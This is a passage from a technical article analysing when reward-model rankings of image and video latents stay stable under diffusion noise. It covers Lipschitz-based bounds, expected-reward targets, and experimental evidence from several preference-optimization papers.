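*Model-Free Learning of Optimal Ergodic Policies in Wireless Systems* (2019) states that, for any globally Lipschitz function, noise shifts the mean score by at most Lσ√d, which again depends on the dimension d. If one mean score falls by this amount and the other rises by it, the margin shrinks by 2Lσ√d. The mean margin m is therefore guaranteed to be positive only if the clean margin exceeds 2Lσ√d. This is the same as the worst-case condition, with σ√d as the length of the noise. Concentration alone doesn't raise the noise level at which a clean ranking is sure to hold.

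Noise can reduce the margin enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose L = 1, σ = 0.1 and d = 16,384, so the noise has a length of about 12.8. Suppose also that the reward is 5 at x_w, falls by 1 per unit of distance until it reaches 0, and stays at 0 for a long way beyond that, while it equals 2 throughout a wide area around x_l. The clean margin is 3. Noise almost always moves x_w to where the reward is 0 and leaves the score of x_l at 2, so the noisy margin is −2. Concentration makes this worse, because the noise length is almost always close to 12.8 and so almost every draw reverses the order.

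Bounding β limits the shift in a different way. To first order, noise in opposite directions changes the score by opposite amounts, and these changes average out. What remains is the effect of curvature, which is at most β‖σε‖²/2 for a single draw. Since the average of ‖ε‖² is d,

|r_σ(x) − r(x)| ≤ βσ²d/2

*Langevin Monte Carlo without smoothness* (2019) covers both bounds with one formula for convex functions. If the gradient changes by at most K‖x − y‖^p between any two points x and y, the bound is Kσ^(1+p)d^((1+p)/2)/(1+p). Setting p = 1 gives the bound with β, and p = 0 gives a bound of the same form as the one with L.

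The reward r(x) = ‖x‖² has β = 2, and its mean score shifts by exactly σ²d, the largest amount the bound allows. This shift is the same at every x, so the average margin doesn't change. The same is true of any quadratic reward. Mean shifts can affect the ranking only if they differ between x_w and x_l, which the bounds on single scores don't account for. The line argument for shared noise does account for this, and it limits the change in the average margin to β‖x_w − x_l‖σ√d. The average margin is the same whether or not the pair shares its noise, so this limit also holds for independent noise.

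If the reward is convex, the ranking tolerates twice as much noise. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) states that smoothing a convex L-Lipschitz function never lowers it and raises it by at most Lσ√d. Neither mean score can fall, so the margin shrinks by at most Lσ√d instead of 2Lσ√d. Trained reward models are not convex in general, so this is of limited use for them.

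Ackermann and colleagues get the same factor of √d in their work on language models. They assume that answers vary around a mean by Gaussian noise Z. From a bound G on the reward's gradient at the mean, they deduce that the slope between any two answers within a radius (S − G)/β of the mean is at most S. The probability that a pair has a steeper slope is then at most twice the probability that Z is longer than this radius. In high dimensions the length of Z hardly varies, so the bound is close to zero if the radius exceeds that length and useless otherwise. G includes β times the average length of Z, so the bound is useful only if S exceeds at least twice that amount. The average length is about σ√d, so the guarantee weakens as the dimension grows.

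### An example with 16,384 dimensions

A latent with four channels of 64 by 64 numbers has d = 16,384, so √d = 128. If the numbers have unit variance, two unrelated latents are about √2 · 128 ≈ 181 apart, and their rewards can differ by at most about 181L. As an arbitrary example, suppose the margin is 5% of that maximum, or 9.05L.

The worst-case guarantee requires 9.05 > 2 · 128σ, so it holds only when the noise's standard deviation σ is below about 0.035, or 3.5% of the latent's standard deviation.

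At σ = 0.7, twenty times the previous value, the flip probability for independent noise is at most exp(−42), or about 7 in 10¹⁹, if the smoothed margin is still 9.05L. With shared noise and no information about β, it is at most exp(−21), or about 8 in 10 billion. Both bounds assume that averaging over the noise leaves the margin unchanged, but at this noise level each mean score could shift by up to 90L, about ten times the margin. The bound for independent noise rises to 3 in 100,000 if half of the margin remains, and to 66%, too weak to be useful, if only a tenth remains.

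A small enough β could guarantee that the ranking survives the noise. With shared noise of length 90, the condition margin > β‖x_w − x_l‖‖δ‖ requires β to be less than about 0.00056L. The gradient could then change by no more than 5% of L over the length of the noise. The reward would have to be almost linear over half the distance between two unrelated latents, which is a demanding requirement for a neural network.

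The reward might also depend on only 100 directions of the latent. Only the noise in those directions would then matter, and its typical length is 10σ instead of 128σ. If the margin is still 9.05L, the worst-case guarantee holds when 9.05 > 20σ, which means σ below about 0.45. But that margin is a strong assumption, because two unrelated latents are only about 14.1 apart in 100 directions, so 9.05L is 64% of the maximum that L allows. With a margin at 5% of the maximum, the limit is again 0.035. For unrelated unit-variance latents, if the margin is a fraction f of the maximum, the worst-case limit on σ is f/√2, whatever the number of directions. Low dimension helps only if the two samples differ mainly in the directions that the reward uses.

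Concentration makes the smoothed margin, the average of the noisy margin, easy to measure. At σ = 0.7, Poincaré's inequality limits the standard deviation of the noisy margin under independent noise to 0.99L, so a single draw is usually within about L of the smoothed margin. If a draw gives −8L for a pair with a clean margin of 9L, the smoothed margin has almost certainly changed sign, because a draw that far below a positive average is very unlikely.

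### What can count as moderate noise

A diffusion or flow model shrinks the sample as well as adding noise to it. Taking α(t) out of the noising formula separates the two effects:

x_t = α(t)[x_0 + (σ(t)/α(t))ε]

If a reward model first divides its input by α(t), the result is the clean sample plus noise of size σ(t)/α(t). This effective noise size replaces σ in the bounds above. In rectified flow it equals t/(1 − t), which is 0.67 at t = 0.4, 1 at t = 0.5 and 2.3 at t = 0.7, and grows without limit as t approaches 1.

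In the example with 16,384 dimensions, the worst-case guarantee of σ = 0.035 corresponds to t = 0.034, while the more favourable case with 100 relevant directions ends at about t = 0.31. If the reward model takes x_t without rescaling, the worst-case guarantee ends slightly earlier, at t = 0.025, because the shrinking also moves the samples. The total movement from x_0 to x_t is t(ε − x_0), which has a length of about 181t.

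The flip bounds reach further, on the assumption that the smoothed margin stays at 9.05L:

| t | Effective noise | Typical noise length | Flip bound, independent noise | Flip bound, shared noise (L only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 32 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 85 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 128 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00004 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 299 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 512 | 28% | 53% |

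The bounds stay below 1% up to about t = 0.68 for independent noise and t = 0.60 for shared noise. Beyond these levels they rise quickly, and the assumption behind them becomes less plausible, since the noise vector at t = 0.7 is already longer than the distance between two unrelated latents.

A noise-conditioned reward model r(x_t, t) is in effect a separate function at each noise level, with its own Lipschitz constant and margins. The flip bounds apply at each level if m is the average margin, L the Lipschitz constant and σ(t) the noise at that level. The model's margin on clean samples implies nothing about the other levels unless there is also a limit on how fast the reward changes with t.

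Papers differ on what counts as "moderate" noise. According to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, SPO collects its training pairs only at "low to medium noise levels", up to timestep 750 of 1,000, because its preference model is inaccurate at higher ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise schedule, timestep 750 has an effective noise of about 4.1. Feng and colleagues place nearly the same effective noise, 4 (t = 0.8 in rectified flow), in the "high-noise regime". In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu and colleagues count t = 0.7 as high and score images at t = 0.4 by default. Even that default has about 19 times the effective noise that the worst-case guarantee covers in the example above. Stable rankings at such levels would need something beyond a small L, such as a nearly linear reward or a margin that persists after smoothing.

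The bounds suggest defining moderate noise relative to a pair's margin. If the margin in the example were 0.5% of the maximum instead of 5%, every limit on the effective noise would be ten times lower. The worst-case guarantee would end at 0.0035, and the flip bound for independent noise would pass 1% at 0.21, or t = 0.17, even if the smoothed margin did not shrink. A noise level of t = 0.4 can therefore be moderate for a pair with a large margin and severe for a pair with a small one in the same training batch.

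## Which ranking is meant once a sample is noisy

Under the guarantees above, a noisy ranking is correct if it matches the clean one. But noise hides what the clean sample was, so a very noisy latent could be an early stage of many different images. Calling one noisy sample better than another can then mean several things, which don't always give the same ranking.

### Three rankings of a noisy pair

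The inherited label ranks x_t^w above x_t^l because an annotator preferred x_w to x_l. It depends only on the clean samples, so the noise cannot change it.

One can also score the noisy samples with a reward model for clean ones and compare r(x_t^w) with r(x_t^l). The bounds based on L and β apply to this comparison, but a stable ranking is of little use if the model's scores for noisy samples are meaningless.

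The expected final reward depends on what the noisy sample could turn into:

V_t(x_t) = E[r(x_0) | x_t]

V_t is the average reward of the clean samples that x_t could have come from, each weighted by its probability given x_t. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a value function. A generator that has learned the data distribution perfectly and adds fresh randomness at each denoising step turns x_t into these clean samples with those same probabilities. V_t is therefore the natural criterion for choosing between two partly denoised images.

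### How the expected final reward changes

Write α and σ for α(t) and σ(t). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean sample x_0 given x_t is proportional to

p(x_0) · exp(−‖x_t − αx_0‖²/(2σ²))

Moving x_t changes the logarithm of this expression at the rate (αx_0 − x_t)/σ². The probabilities must still add up to one, which removes the average of this rate over the plausible clean samples. What remains is

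∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) = (α/σ²)(x_0 − E[x_0 | x_t])

Multiplying by r(x_0) and averaging gives the gradient of the expected final reward:

∇V_t(x_t) = (α/σ²) · Cov(r(x_0), x_0 | x_t)

Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021) prove a more general identity in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*. It covers the average of any quantity that depends on the noisy observation only through the clean signal, and the same formula follows from it. The formula doesn't contain the gradient of r. V_t rises towards the plausible clean samples with higher rewards and is flat wherever all the plausible clean samples have the same reward.

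A smooth r keeps V_t close to the clean reward. Let D be the average distance from the actual clean sample x_0 to the clean samples that x_t could have come from. Each of their rewards differs from r(x_0) by at most L times its distance, so V_t(x_t) differs from r(x_0) by at most LD. The expected final reward is therefore sure to agree with r's clean ranking if

margin > L(D_w + D_l)

This condition resembles the earlier worst-case one, but it uses the spread of the plausible clean samples instead of the length of the noise. L only has to bound the slope of r among clean samples, because V_t never applies r to a noisy one. The condition is conservative because it assumes the steepest slope everywhere. In the SD-Turbo measurements along denoising trajectories from *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, the mean slope was 8 to 14 times smaller than the maximum.

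### Six clean samples

Suppose the only clean samples are −5, −4, −3, 3, 4 and 5, all equally likely, with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0 and 0.9. Noise with standard deviation σ moves them without shrinking them (α = 1). The clean reward is 1 at −4 and 0 at 4, so −4 is labelled as preferred in that pair.

At the points −4 and 4 themselves, V is higher at −4 when σ is below about 0.92 and higher at 4 when σ is above it. At σ = 0.3, a clean sample 1 away from either point has only 0.004 times the weight of the one at the point itself, so V is 0.99 at −4 and 0.01 at 4. At σ = 2, the relative weight of each neighbour is 0.88. The reward of 1 at −4 then has little more than a third of the total weight and V falls to 0.36, while V at 4 rises to 0.57 because both neighbours of 4 have a reward of 0.9.

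The clean reward still scores these two points 1 and 0 at every noise level, so its ranking matches the label and conflicts with V's. V still ranks the second point higher after both points shift right by 1, with values of 0.36 and 0.58 at σ = 2. The label correctly identifies the better clean sample, but at σ = 2 a generator would do better on average by continuing from 4.

If the rewards are instead 0.9, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, the pair's clean scores do not change, but the reward varies slowly within each cluster.

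| Reward within clusters | σ | V at −4 | V at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| varies quickly | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| varies quickly | 2 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| varies slowly | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| varies slowly | 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| varies slowly | 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

With the slow reward, the gap between these two points shrinks towards zero as σ grows, but their order never reverses. At σ = 2, where D is 0.64 for each sample, only the slow reward meets the condition above. The quick reward has L = 1 among the clean samples, so it needs a margin above 1.29, but its margin is 1. The slow reward has L = 0.13, so a margin of 0.17 would be enough.

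Guidance requires a slightly different average when the aim is to sample from the generator's original distribution reweighted by exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ gives more weight to high rewards. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact guidance term is then the gradient of log E[exp(r(x_0)/λ) | x_t], approximates it by the gradient of V_t divided by λ, and bounds the error. The two averages can rank samples differently. With the quick reward at σ = 2 and λ = 0.1, λ times this logarithm is 0.90 at −4 and 0.86 at 4, so −4 ranks higher again. The emphasis on high rewards is strong enough that a one-in-three chance of 1 counts for more than a two-in-three chance of 0.9.

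### Ranking samples at each step

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, object that D3PO can mislabel intermediate samples by giving them the label of the finished images. They treat denoising as a sequence of decisions with a reward only at the end, and show that the value of reaching a noisy sample is the expected reward of the finished image. The actual finished image is one of many that the noisy sample could have led to, so its reward may be far from the average. They also show pairs of images whose ranking, according to two different reward models, differs from that of their noisy precursors.

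TailorPO draws two candidates for the next step from the same noisy sample and ranks them by an estimate of V_t. To compute this estimate, it predicts the average clean image E[x_0 | x_t] in one step and scores that image with an ordinary reward model, so it needs no reward model for noisy samples. The better candidate becomes the winner in training and the starting point for the next step. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) calls this estimate the most straightforward one, and *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that most methods for steering a generator while it samples rely on it.

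But the reward of the average image can differ from the average reward by up to L times the average distance between the plausible clean images and their mean, so this way of ranking also needs a smooth reward. In the six-point example at σ = 2, the mean of the plausible clean samples for a noisy sample at −4 is −3.99. If the quick reward is linear between neighbouring points, the estimate gives −4 a score of 0.99 and 4 a score of 0.01. This ranks −4 above 4, as the inherited label does, while V ranks 4 above −4. With the slow reward, both the estimate and V rank −4 higher.

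Ren and colleagues checked the estimate against the mean reward of 100 images generated from each noisy sample. For an aesthetic score, the original generator's average error was 0.5% at step 1 and 5.5% at step 12 of 20, where higher steps are noisier. For a reward based on JPEG file size, it was 22.6% at step 12. They did not check steps 16 and 20, which the method also trains on. They argue that small errors don't matter because training uses only the order of the candidates. But an error of 5.5% is about 0.3 points on the aesthetic scale, and TailorPO improved the score by only 0.87 points, from 5.79 to 6.66. The argument probably depends on the two candidates having similar errors, which is plausible since they start from the same noisy sample.

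It is less clear that better ranking explains the improvement. Ranking at each step, without the shared starting point, raised the aesthetic score to 6.40, while D3PO reached 6.46 with inherited labels. Adding the shared starting point raised it to 6.69. The comparison is loose because the D3PO figure is an average over three runs, while the others come from a single random seed. But Ren and colleagues give another reason for sharing the starting point. When the two samples in a pair start from different noisy samples, the training gradient contains a term that can push the generator towards the losing sample. Sharing the starting point removes this term, however the pair is ranked.

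SPO also draws its candidates from one noisy sample, but Liang and colleagues rank them with their step-aware preference model instead of an ordinary reward model. For the larger generator SDXL, neighbouring steps differ too little, so each candidate goes through several denoising steps before the preference model compares them. A label for two finished images may reflect a difference in layout that candidates from the same noisy sample don't have.

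### What inherited labels teach

One reply to the objection is that the inherited labels used to train SPO's preference model can be wrong for a particular noisy pair and still be informative on average. A reward model is trained on many pairs, and similar noisy samples come from different clean ones. If the model fits the labels well, it learns how often the clean sample behind one noisy sample is preferred to the one behind the other.

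The quick reward at σ = 2 is again the example, with independent noise and an annotator who always prefers the higher reward. When a noisy pair lies at −4 and 4, the clean sample behind 4 wins in 41% of cases, the one behind −4 wins in 36%, and the rest are ties. The clean pair (−4, 4) contributes the opposite label, but pairs such as (−3, 3) outweigh it, so a model trained on enough of these labelled noisy pairs would rank 4 higher, as V does. With shared noise, the clean sample behind 4 still wins more often, in 64% of cases.

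If each noisy sample is given its clean image's score rather than a label, a model trained on those scores can target V_t exactly. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) joins the early layers of a diffusion model to the late layers of a reward model for clean images. It then trains the combination to predict, from a noisy latent, the score that the original reward model gave the clean image. With squared error, the best possible prediction is V_t = E[r(x_0) | x_t], the expected clean-image score given the noisy latent. This also avoids the shortcut of scoring an average image, which the paper describes as substantially biased at high noise.

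With labels, the result only approximates V_t, because a sample can have a higher average reward than another and still lose most comparisons with it. Suppose one noisy sample leads to a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise, while another always leads to 1. The first has an expected reward of 3, compared with 1 for the second, but loses 70% of the comparisons. A smooth reward makes such cases rarer, since plausible clean samples that lie close together can't have such different rewards.

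The averaging also assumes that the noisy training samples resemble those the generator produces. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) criticises SPO for training its preference model on noised clean images, and attributes SPO's focus on fine detail and limited gains in prompt matching to the resulting mismatch. Liang and colleagues also report limited gains in prompt matching, but they designed SPO to concentrate on detail, so the mismatch needn't be the cause.

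Another way to defend inherited labels is to select the pairs. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* describes a winner with better details but a weaker match to its prompt. Heavy noise hides the details first, so the loser may deserve the higher rank once both images are noisy. Such conflicts are common in Pick-a-Pic, a large set of human comparisons of generated images, where over 70% of the winners score below the loser on either an aesthetic score or a prompt-matching score. The paper keeps only pairs whose winner is at least as good on two prompt-matching scores and at most 0.5 points worse on the aesthetic score, which leaves about a third of the 511,840 pairs. It hypothesizes that the rankings of these pairs are stable under noise. The strictest filter, which allowed no aesthetic deficit, made the model overfit to aesthetics and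 neglect the prompt, so filtering also changes which preferences the model learns.

A model can also treat the label as less certain. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* does this with a Thurstone variance that is the same for all samples at a given noise level. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) adds a variance that the model predicts for each noisy sample. The six-point example shows why samples at the same noise level may need different variances. At σ = 2, the variance of the clean reward given a noisy sample at −4 is 0.23 with the quick reward and about 0.003 with the slow one.

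### A different function at each noise level

The target of a noise-conditioned reward model r(x_t, t) is V_t, which changes with the noise level t. If the clean reward is smooth, V_t is more likely to agree with the inherited labels, but V_t itself may not be smooth.

The simplest counterexample has two equally likely clean samples, −1 and 1, with r(x) = x and therefore L = 1. V is the average clean sample given the noisy one, and Dytso and colleagues give the formula tanh(x/σ²), again with α = 1. Its steepest slope is 1/σ², which is 0.25 at σ = 2, about 11 at σ = 0.3 and 100 at σ = 0.1. At low noise, V is nearly a step from −1 to 1, because a small movement near zero changes which clean sample is more likely. A reward model with a much smaller Lipschitz constant couldn't match V there. At σ = 0.1, the steep part is very unlikely to change the ranking of −1 and 1, since the noise would have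 to move a sample about ten standard deviations to reach it.

If the clean samples follow a standard Gaussian distribution instead, V has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/(1 + σ²), so it is smoother than r at every noise level. The target's smoothness therefore depends on the gaps between clean samples as well as on the reward. Training is another source of steepness, because it fits the scores at the noisy samples in the data without directly limiting the slope between them.

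The scale of the scores can also change with t. In the model from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu and colleagues measured an average margin of 0.27 at t = 0.01 and 1.41 at t = 0.8. Their training loss divides each margin by the standard deviation of the assumed score error, which is 0.14 at t = 0.01 and 1.61 at t = 0.8. In those units, the average margin falls from 1.9 to 0.9, which is consistent with the shrinking gaps in V.

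## What experiments show about rankings under noise

The bounds above concern how often noise reverses a reward model's own ranking. Most experiments instead measure how often the model's ranking of a noisy pair matches an annotator's label for the clean pair. Similar accuracy at two noise levels is weak evidence that the rankings are the same, because the model may misrank different pairs at each level. In *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, the smaller latent reward model (LRM) matched annotators' labels on 65.46% of test pairs when it scored clean latents, and on 67.21% when it scored latents at timestep 200 of 1,000. At least 1.75% of the pairs must have changed order between the two levels, and as many as 67% could have if the model misranked no pair at both levels.

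### Accuracy can rise with noise

Like LRM, the reward model DiNa-LRM from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu et al., 2026) improves with moderate noise. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 800,000 image pairs and tested it on four sets of human comparisons. Average accuracy was highest when they scored the images at noise levels between about t = 0.3 and 0.7, and lower at t = 0 and t = 0.8. Timestep 200 on LRM's noise schedule has an effective noise of about 0.57, which corresponds to t = 0.36 in rectified flow, so both models do well in the same range.

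The likely reason is that both models start from a network pretrained to remove noise. Such a network is trained on few perfectly clean latents, and its internal features may be more informative when there is some noise to remove. Liu and colleagues suggest that intermediate noise best balances preserving an image's content with bringing out the differences that matter for preferences.

Neither result tests smoothness, because the function changes with the noise level. Better features can improve accuracy however steep the reward is, so a smooth reward and a steep one could produce the same accuracy curve.

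*Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a video reward model's accuracy barely changed with the noise level t. Annotators labelled generated videos of people as good or bad based on whether the motion was plausible and the bodies kept their shape. The reward model, built from the first eight blocks of the video generator Wan2.1, learned to predict these labels from noisy latents. Its accuracy was 83.4% for t up to 0.2, 85.0% between 0.2 and 0.4, and 83.4% above 0.8. With about 400 test videos, each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the differences may be due to chance. Mi and colleagues had also removed videos with middling or mixed ratings, so the test mostly lacks close calls, which noise should affect most.

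The shape of the curve depends on the architecture. The main model combines its features with a learned weighted average. A version that instead took the maximum of each feature fell from 80.6% at the lowest noise levels to 73.7% at the highest, while a version that used all 40 blocks of the generator rose from 79.9% to 85.0%. All three learned from the same inherited labels, so the fall in one doesn't show that the labels become wrong at high noise.

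Averaging can recover coarse structure from latents that are more than four fifths noise, which makes an accuracy above 80% plausible. At t = 0.9, the noise in each number is nine times as strong as the video. Averaging 1,000 neighbouring numbers with the same underlying value leaves the video's contribution at 0.1 of that value and cuts the noise from 0.9 to about 0.03. Mi and colleagues similarly argue that severe deformities remain detectable as errors in large-scale geometry.

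The reward model may also judge videos partly by the text prompt and, in the image-to-video version, the first frame, since some prompts and frames are probably harder to animate than others. The dataset has only one generated video for each combination of prompt and first frame, so no good and bad video share both. When Mi and colleagues trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, they paired good and bad videos at random. That model reached 87.8% accuracy above t = 0.8 and 73.5% below t = 0.2. Pairs with the same prompt and first frame would show how much of this accuracy comes from the noisy video itself.

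Noise also helped the model judge videos from unfamiliar generators. After training only on Wan2.1 videos, it scored videos from HunyuanVideo and Veo 3, and its accuracy rose steadily from 70% at the lowest noise levels to 81% at the highest. Mi and colleagues attribute this to "fingerprints", fine textures specific to one generator. At low noise, the reward model learns to rely on these textures, which differ in other generators' videos, but heavy noise hides them. The labels in this test focused on deformed bodies, which probably favours high noise because a misplaced limb is a large-scale error. If the explanation is right, some of the clean rankings that changed under noise were mistakes, and a model that kept its clean ranking at every noise level would have kept those mistakes.

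### Rewards trained only on clean samples

Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained versions of DiNa-LRM at a single noise level and compared them with a version trained on levels drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

| Noise level in training | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 74.4% | 59.2% | 64.93% |
| t = 0.2 | 74.7% | 62.9% | 66.29% |
| t = 0.7 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 68.75% |
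| all levels | 75.1% | 78.7% | 70.68% |

The training pairs came from HPDv3, and training with noise made little difference on that dataset's test pairs. About 85% of the total improvement from training at all noise levels instead of only at t = 0 came from HPDv2, an older dataset. This resembles the video result, where noise mattered most for unfamiliar generators. Training at t = 0.7 alone gave three quarters of the improvement on HPDv2, so much of the benefit did not require varied noise levels.

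If Liu and colleagues also scored the images at their default of t = 0.4 here, the model trained at t = 0 was scoring inputs of a kind it was not trained on. But it still reached 74.4% on HPDv3, so this mismatch alone would be unlikely to explain its poor result on HPDv2.

Mi and colleagues tested the video reward model that Liu and colleagues (2025) built on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. The reward model was trained on finished videos. Mi and colleagues generated videos in 40 denoising steps and predicted the finished video from each intermediate latent in a single step. They then decoded each prediction and scored its motion quality. The average score fluctuated strongly between early and late steps, so they concluded that the reward model generalises poorly to high noise.

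This doesn't show that its rankings fail, because shifting every video's score by the same amount changes the average but not the ranking. The lower scores for motion might even have been correct, since the inputs were decoded predictions, which tend to be blurry at high noise. Testing the ranking would require comparing the scores of rival videos at each step.

The clearest evidence against rewards trained only on clean samples comes from guidance experiments. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one latent reward model on noised videos and another on clean ones, and used the gradient of each to steer a generator towards better motion. Videos guided by the noise-trained reward won 74.6% of comparisons with unguided videos, while those guided by the clean-trained reward won 38.6%. A rate of 50% would mean that guidance made no difference. They also tried predicting the clean video from the noisy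 latent and taking the gradient through that prediction, but the resulting videos had no meaningful content.

The paper's other percentages for these prompts match fractions of 71, such as 54/71 = 76.06%, which suggests about 70 comparisons. The standard error would then be about 6 points. The 36-point gap between the two rewards is far too large to be chance, but chance might explain why the clean-trained reward fell short of 50%. The paper's own vision-language reward model judged the comparisons. It was trained on the same human preference data used elsewhere in the project, so the win rates may overstate what people would notice.

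Guidance depends on the reward's gradient, and a model can rank two noisy videos correctly even if its gradient at each of them points in an unhelpful direction. For example, adding the small, rapidly oscillating term 0.01·sin(1000x₁) to the linear reward 3x₁ + 4x₂ changes any margin by at most 0.02, but the term's slope reaches 10, twice the slope of the original reward. The failure of guidance therefore suggests that the clean-trained reward has misleading gradients on noisy latents, but it doesn't show how often the reward ranks them incorrectly.

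### Training generators at high noise

Latent preference optimization (LPO), the method that uses LRM, trains the generator on noisy samples up to timestep 950, whereas SPO stops at 750. On Stable Diffusion 1.5's schedule, this raises the maximum effective noise from about 4.1 to 10.9. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* tests this extension by training on different timestep ranges and scoring the finished images with PickScore and ImageReward, two reward models for clean images.

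| Timesteps used in training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| none (original generator) | 20.56 | 0.01 |
| 0–200 | 20.46 | −0.10 |
| 250–450 | 20.76 | 0.14 |
| 500–700 | 20.95 | 0.16 |
| 750–950 | 21.54 | 0.63 |
| 0–700 | 21.02 | 0.31 |
| 0–950 | 21.69 | 0.66 |

The noisiest range alone produced 87% of the full improvement in PickScore. Training on the least noisy range made the generator slightly worse. In the same evaluation, SPO scored 21.22 and LPO restricted to timesteps 0–700 scored 21.02, so LPO's lead on PickScore came from the high-noise steps that SPO leaves out. PickScore may favour SPO, whose preference model is based on it. On ImageReward, even the restricted LPO beat SPO, 0.31 to 0.17.

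These improvements are strong evidence that LRM ranks high-noise candidates better than chance, but they don't show that it ranks them more accurately than low-noise ones. Early denoising steps decide an image's layout and style, so a moderately accurate ranking at those steps can have more effect than a very accurate ranking of texture. LPO also discards candidates whose scores are too close, and fewer pairs passed this test at small timesteps, which left less training data for the low-noise ranges.

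Mi and colleagues found a different pattern when they used their reward model to train a video generator. Training on all denoising steps raised an average of several quality measures from 81.0 to 89.6. Training only on the first third of the steps, where noise is highest, raised it to 82.3, compared with 87.0 for the middle third and 85.0 for the last. The average includes scores from the reward model they were optimising, and their method follows the reward's gradient, whereas LPO learns from ranked pairs. Either difference could have affected the results, and the two studies don't establish how useful high-noise rewards are in general.

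Liu and colleagues (2025) had a problem at high noise with a third method, which trains the generator directly on preference pairs. The loss derived for this method gives more weight to high noise levels. On one prompt set, the generator trained with this loss beat the original on prompt matching in only 28.1% of comparisons, while a version trained without the extra weight won 68.3%. On motion quality, the version with the extra weight did better, winning 91.2% against 81.0%. They suggest uneven training across noise levels as the cause. Unreliable inherited labels at high noise could also be the cause, but the extra weight also lets the generator move further from its starting point at those levels, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

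The filter that selects LRM's training pairs provides indirect evidence about inherited labels. A generator trained with the filtered reward model reached a PickScore of 21.69, compared with 21.49 without the filter, and scored 48.4 instead of 45.7 on GenEval, a test of prompt matching. These gains could arise because the remaining labels were more stable under noise or because they were better labels for the clean images. Comparing the two reward models' accuracy at each noise level would help separate these explanations, since extra stability should matter most at high noise levels.

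### How often the order changes between draws

Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the stability of individual rankings. They took 1,000 pairs from HPDv3, added noise to each pair ten times at each of five noise levels, and had DiNa-LRM rank every noisy version. For each pair, they recorded the share of rankings that disagreed with the majority. The first three columns below give their results. The other columns follow from the score variances they report.

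| t | Draws against the majority | Average margin | Standard deviation of one image's score | Lower bound on typical slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.27 | 0.026 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.56 | 0.067 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 2.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The rankings were consistent across noise draws. Even at t = 0.8, where the latent is four fifths noise, 94% of the draws agreed with the majority for their pair. DiNa-LRM disagrees with annotators on about a quarter of HPDv3 pairs, so at its default level of t = 0.4, random variation between draws can account for only a small part of its errors.

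The average of 2.3% at t = 0.4 covers large differences between pairs. If a pair had the average margin and its two scores varied independently with roughly Gaussian errors, its order would flip in about 1 draw in 100,000. The measured rate is more than 2,000 times as high, so most of the changes must come from pairs with much smaller margins or unusually variable scores. The average would be the same if 6% of the pairs were ordered at random and the rest never changed. At t = 0.8, that share would be 17%. (Over ten draws, the less frequent order of a randomly ordered pair appears in 38% of the draws on average, not 50%.) These differences support defining moderate noise relative to a pair's margin.

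Noisy draws can agree with one another and still reverse the clean ranking. In the earlier example of a reward with a narrow peak, almost every draw reverses the order, so the measured disagreement between draws would be close to zero. Comparing each pair's majority order at each noise level with its order at t = 0 or 0.01 would detect such reversals.

### How steep the tested rewards are

The last column of the table estimates the slope from the variation of the scores, using the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. At t = 0.4, dividing the standard deviation of 0.155 by the noise level gives a typical slope of at least 0.39, so L must also be at least 0.39.

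DiNa-LRM's score changes least at t = 0.01, but only because there is so little noise. Per unit of distance, it changes far more than at the other noise levels. Rankings are thus most consistent at the noise level with the highest lower bound on the slope and the smallest average margin.

The worst-case guarantee can't explain why rankings stay consistent at higher noise. For a pair with the average margin at t = 0.4, the margin-to-Lipschitz ratio is at most 0.93/0.39, or 2.4. The guarantee would require a ratio above 102 even in a latent with only 16,384 dimensions, where noise at this level has a length of about 51. With independent noise, Cantelli's inequality applied to the measured variance limits the probability of the wrong sign to about 5% for a pair with this average margin and typical variance. Rankings can stay consistent because random noise rarely moves a sample in the direction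 in which the score changes fastest.

The same fact makes it hard to interpret the ratios of at most 0.0025 that *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* reports for SD-Turbo's denoising trajectories. In 16,384 dimensions, only about 1/128 of the length of a random movement lies along the gradient. Dividing DiNa-LRM's typical score change at t = 0.4 by the length of the noise would give a ratio of about 0.003, even though the model's slope is at least 0.39. A denoising trajectory is not a random movement, but it also covers very few of the available directions, so the slope in another direction could be a hundred times as large as the ratio along the trajectory.

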